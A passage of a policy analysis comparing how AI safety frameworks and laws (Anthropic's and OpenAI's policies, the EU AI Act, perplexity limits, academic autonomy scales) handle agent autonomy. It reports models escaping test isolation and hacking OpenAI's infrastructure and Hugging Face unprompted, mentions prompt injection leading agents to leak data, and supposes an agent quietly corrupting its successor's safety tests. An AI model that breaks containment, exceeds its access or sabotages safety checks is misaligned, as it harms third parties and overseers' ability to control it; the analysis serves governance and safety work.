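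Anthropic originally tested autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Like METR's time horizon, such a test mostly measures competence, and it would have been of little use by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was well past eight hours. By then Anthropic was asking whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It decided that Opus 4.6 could not. It also wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

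### Anthropic's current thresholds

The version in force since July 2026 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two involve autonomy.

A model can cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would otherwise be, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Twice as fast means two years of progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing and efficiency, they would improve 81-fold at the doubled rate, not 18-fold.

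Replacing the whole research staff requires a great deal of autonomy, but doubling the pace of progress might require very little, because people could still direct every project if AI made them productive enough. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold pace at Anthropic in October 2026 is close to this threshold. It doesn't show that the threshold was met, because the policy also requires double the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic achieved before AI contributed much. The July revision added that steady overall progress would not count, even if AI were making up for a severe slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

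The other threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Reliance and access depend on how an organisation uses a model, so the same model can cross this threshold in one job and not in another. Anthropic accordingly calls its list "capability or usage" thresholds.

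Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and how it uses an unreleased model also determines whether the reports must cover that model. At a minimum, they must cover any model that Anthropic deploys internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The policy doesn't define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous", so Anthropic could argue that an agent's work isn't fully autonomous if a researcher reads a summary of it every Friday.

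Crossing a threshold also has weaker consequences than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. If a model crosses the automated research threshold, Anthropic must have outsiders review any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers the model. Anthropic promises to delay development only in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

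### OpenAI's Critical threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two kinds of threshold, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". The definition of Critical therefore includes autonomy, but only as a condition under which the model must show its skill. Feng and colleagues' objection to such conditions applies here, because an attacker would guide a model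 that needed an occasional hint.

The words "with the right tools and access" mean that a model's level doesn't depend on what any user allows it to do. An incident earlier in 2026 illustrates why this is sensible. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which the company ran its models with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

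That test permitted the agents little autonomy, since they were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. A rule based only on permissions would have classed the test as contained. Permissions limit a model only while it is unable or unwilling to get around them, so a regulator also has to know what the model can do.

OpenAI has since added precautions that depend more on the setting. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework and that new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning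 run. This is a good stage for a check because models acquire much of their skill at long tasks through reinforcement learning.

### Autonomy in the EU AI Act

The first definition in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's preamble explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. "Varying levels" requires very little autonomy, so both a chatbot and an agent that runs all night qualify. A simple backup script has plenty of autonomy and is excluded only because it infers nothing.

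The Act does not define levels of autonomy, and few duties depend on them. The main exception concerns high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Human oversight of these systems must be proportionate to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. The principle is sensible, but a company and a regulator could easily disagree about what it requires, because the Act has no scale for measuring autonomy.

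The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the whole European market or society, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The amount of computing used in training is easy to count and known before release, but it does not indicate whether the model will answer questions or run a company's servers.

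Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to ability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the state of the art. California's law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, so it may not cover most of them, depending on how McCandlish counted. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of them, but it will have the same problem if training keeps requiring less compute.

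The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users. One criterion, on benchmarks and evaluations, covers autonomy along with the model's ability to learn new tasks, its scalability and the tools it can use. A model with 10,000 registered business users is presumed to have a high impact on the market, but the annex gives no figure for autonomy.

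An official applying the autonomy criterion would have to choose a measure. Feng and colleagues' levels would not help, because one model can support products at all five, and the Commission might be deciding before customers had produced any usage data. METR's time horizon is a flawed measure of independence, but it seems the most practical choice because it at least concerns the model.

### What the Code of Practice adds

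The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety chapter lists loss of control among the four risks that signatories must always assess. The other three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The Code also lists possible sources of risk under three headings. Capabilities include operating autonomously, planning over long periods and automating AI research. Propensities include lawlessness and resisting changes to a goal. "Affordances", features of a model's situation, include its access to tools and the level of human oversight. This list is much better than the Act's single phrase, because a developer that follows it has to consider what a model can do alone, what it tends to do and what people let it do. But the Code sets no levels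 for any of these sources. Each company defines its own tiers of acceptable risk, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

The incidents of 2026 may test how far these rules reach. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

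The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but excludes "testing in real world conditions". It is unclear whether it applies to OpenAI's test, because OpenAI intended its agents to stay in an isolated environment but they broke into a real company's systems. If the developer's intention decides the matter, the Act will apply least to agents that exceed their permitted autonomy during a test, even though those are the cases that worried the Commission. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly addresses this by applying the company's process for EU and Californian rules to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight.

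Few governments have written rules specifically for AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) identifies Singapore's January 2026 framework as apparently the only formal one. That framework describes agents as planning over several steps to achieve objectives that a user defines, which does not easily fit an agent that chooses its own objective.

### A limit based on predicting text

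OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits do not mention autonomy, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The essay refers to perplexity as a yardstick, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested eight days earlier.

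Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token (a word or part of a word), assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to around 0.68–0.7. If the logarithm is the natural one, that is a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers would agree not to pass a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

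*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that companies' scores are not comparable because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models each give the correct word a probability of 1/16. The model that treats the word as one token has a perplexity of 16. The model that splits it into two tokens, with a probability of 1/4 each, has a perplexity of 4, although both predict the word equally well. Developers could fix this by using the same test passages and dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

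A more serious problem is that perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan published the company's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

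That last effect matters especially for autonomy. A company that had reached the limit could keep the same pretrained model and use reinforcement learning to make it better at working through long tasks without help. It could also build a better scaffold or remove approval steps. These changes could turn an assistant into an agent that runs for a week, while its perplexity stayed the same. The limit might speed up this shift, because companies would put more effort into the stages of development it didn't restrict.

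Perplexity has an advantage over any measure of permitted autonomy because a developer can calculate it before anybody uses the model. According to 机器之心, the curves Anthropic published include three unreleased internal models from August, September and November. A limit on training has to work before a model is in use, when there are no permissions to inspect. Pachocki also presents perplexity as a way to anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

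In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) dismisses the idea as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on Pachocki's version, which would tie a first limit to a concrete achievement in monitoring. Pachocki also wants to base the limits on perplexity "and other measurements". If one of those were how long a fully trained model can work alone, the limits would then account for the change from assistant to agent.

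### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers would put autonomy at the centre of the rules. Mitchell and colleagues, who wrote their paper at Hugging Face in 2025, argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. Their scale classifies systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls:

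| Type | What the model decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | When to use each function | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function | Which functions to carry out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it starts |

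Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that ordinary faults become more dangerous as people give up control. If a simple processor makes a mistake, the user gets a wrong sentence. A model that makes the same mistake while choosing a tool may take a wrong action, and a multi-step agent may base its later actions on the result. Outsiders can also exploit this loss of control by planting instructions that lead an agent to leak confidential information, which they then use against its owner. An agent at the top of the scale, which is free to write any code, could write code that overrides human control.

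They acknowledge that an agent that needs less guidance is more helpful, so the benefits and risks of autonomy can rise together. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, because they think these offer a better balance.

Their evidence comes from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, so it supports a reasoned argument but not an estimate of how fast risk grows. Anthropic's comparison of permission modes appears to be a counterexample because serious harm was less common in auto mode than with manual approval. Removing people from individual decisions can therefore coincide with less harm if something else checks the work.

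The definition also ranks some systems oddly. A chatbot that writes and runs a ten-line program to average some numbers creates and executes new code, which puts it at the top of the table even if the program runs in a sealed environment. The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" may exempt it, but then the constraints determine its level, not the code. An unsupervised agent with a fixed set of tools for making payments ranks lower, as a multi-step agent.

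In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) adopt a three-level scale of autonomy. Systems at the first level achieve objectives that people set, those at the second adapt to changes in their environment, and those at the third develop their own objectives. They oppose third-level systems that lack responsible human oversight. Their objection is to what Castelfranchi calls motivational autonomy, so a coding agent that works all night on an assigned bug would be acceptable.

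This version covers initiative but misses dangerous systems that follow orders. Adewumi and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss autonomous weapons, which they regard as an existential threat even at the second level if nobody oversees them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are also a difficult case, because they may have been pursuing the goal of a test that people had set. If so, Adewumi and colleagues' line would not have distinguished them from any other agent with an assignment.

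### Aguirre's triple combination

The 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes regulating AI systems based on how they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that systems high in all three properties are the most dangerous. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in only one field, and a self-driving car is autonomous in only one activity. A system with all three properties could replace people in most of what they do and would be much harder to control.

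Requirements would increase with the number of properties in which a system is strong. Developers would need approval before training a system that is strong in all three, and would face strict liability for the harm it caused. The essay also proposes capping computation at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second in use. By McCandlish's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of the training cap, so regulation of such models would have to rely mainly on the three properties.

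This approach is attractive because it leaves room for very capable tools. A company could build a powerful scientific model and avoid the strictest rules by keeping people in charge of what it does. Capability thresholds and perplexity limits don't give companies that incentive.

But autonomy is much easier to add than intelligence or generality. A developer could leave out the scaffold and sell a model as strong only in intelligence and generality, and a customer could then add autonomy with a simple loop. To prevent this, regulators would have to rate the model by the most autonomous system that anyone could readily build from it. Nearly every strong general model would then be in the top tier, and developers would lose the incentive to keep people in charge.

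Counting properties also has some of the faults of adding up an agentic profile. An autonomous hacking program is strong in autonomy and intelligence, while a chatbot that answers hard questions on every subject is strong in intelligence and generality. Each has two of the three properties, but they need very different precautions. Someone also still has to decide how much autonomy counts as "high", a question the AI Act leaves open.

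### Two uses of one model

Suppose an AI company has a model at OpenAI's Critical level for hacking and uses it in two ways. In the first, the model has no tools, and employees paste training code into a chat window and ask questions about it. In the second, the model runs experiments overnight. It can edit its successor's training code and the tests used to judge whether that successor is safe, and nobody approves the changes individually.

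| Rule | Chat window | Overnight agent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Applies | Applies |
| The EU's computing threshold | Same count | Same count |
| A perplexity limit | Same score | Same score |
| Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI | Probably not met, for lack of access | Plausibly met |
| Mitchell and colleagues' scale | Simple processor | Fully autonomous, if nothing restricts its code |
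| Adewumi and colleagues' scale | Pursues a set objective | Pursues a set objective, and adapts |

If the model suggested a subtly faulty change to the safety tests in the chat window, an engineer would have to accept it and type it in. The overnight agent could make the same change itself, and the company might rely on the faulty tests for months. A rule about autonomy could require the company to keep the agent away from the safety tests, or to have someone else review every change to them, without adding any requirements for the chat window.

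The shared classification is still useful because the company has to protect the model's parameters equally well in both cases. A thief who stole them would not be bound by either set of permissions. The company could also turn the chat assistant into an agent in an afternoon. A company that had only an autonomy rule might guard the model poorly because its official uses were harmless.

A company should use a capability threshold to decide how well to protect a model and test its containment, and an autonomy rule to decide what the model may access and who checks its work. With only a capability threshold, the company must apply the same precautions whether the model runs in a chat window or as an agent, so they will be either too strict for chat or too weak for the agent.

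A rule on autonomy is harder to enforce than a rule on abilities, because a company tests a model's abilities a few times but may change the model's permissions every day. Anthropic's proposal for public measures of AI development also covers how well companies oversee agents on their own systems. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Evaluators with that access could check whether the overnight agent was still barred from the safety tests, which testing the model would not reveal.
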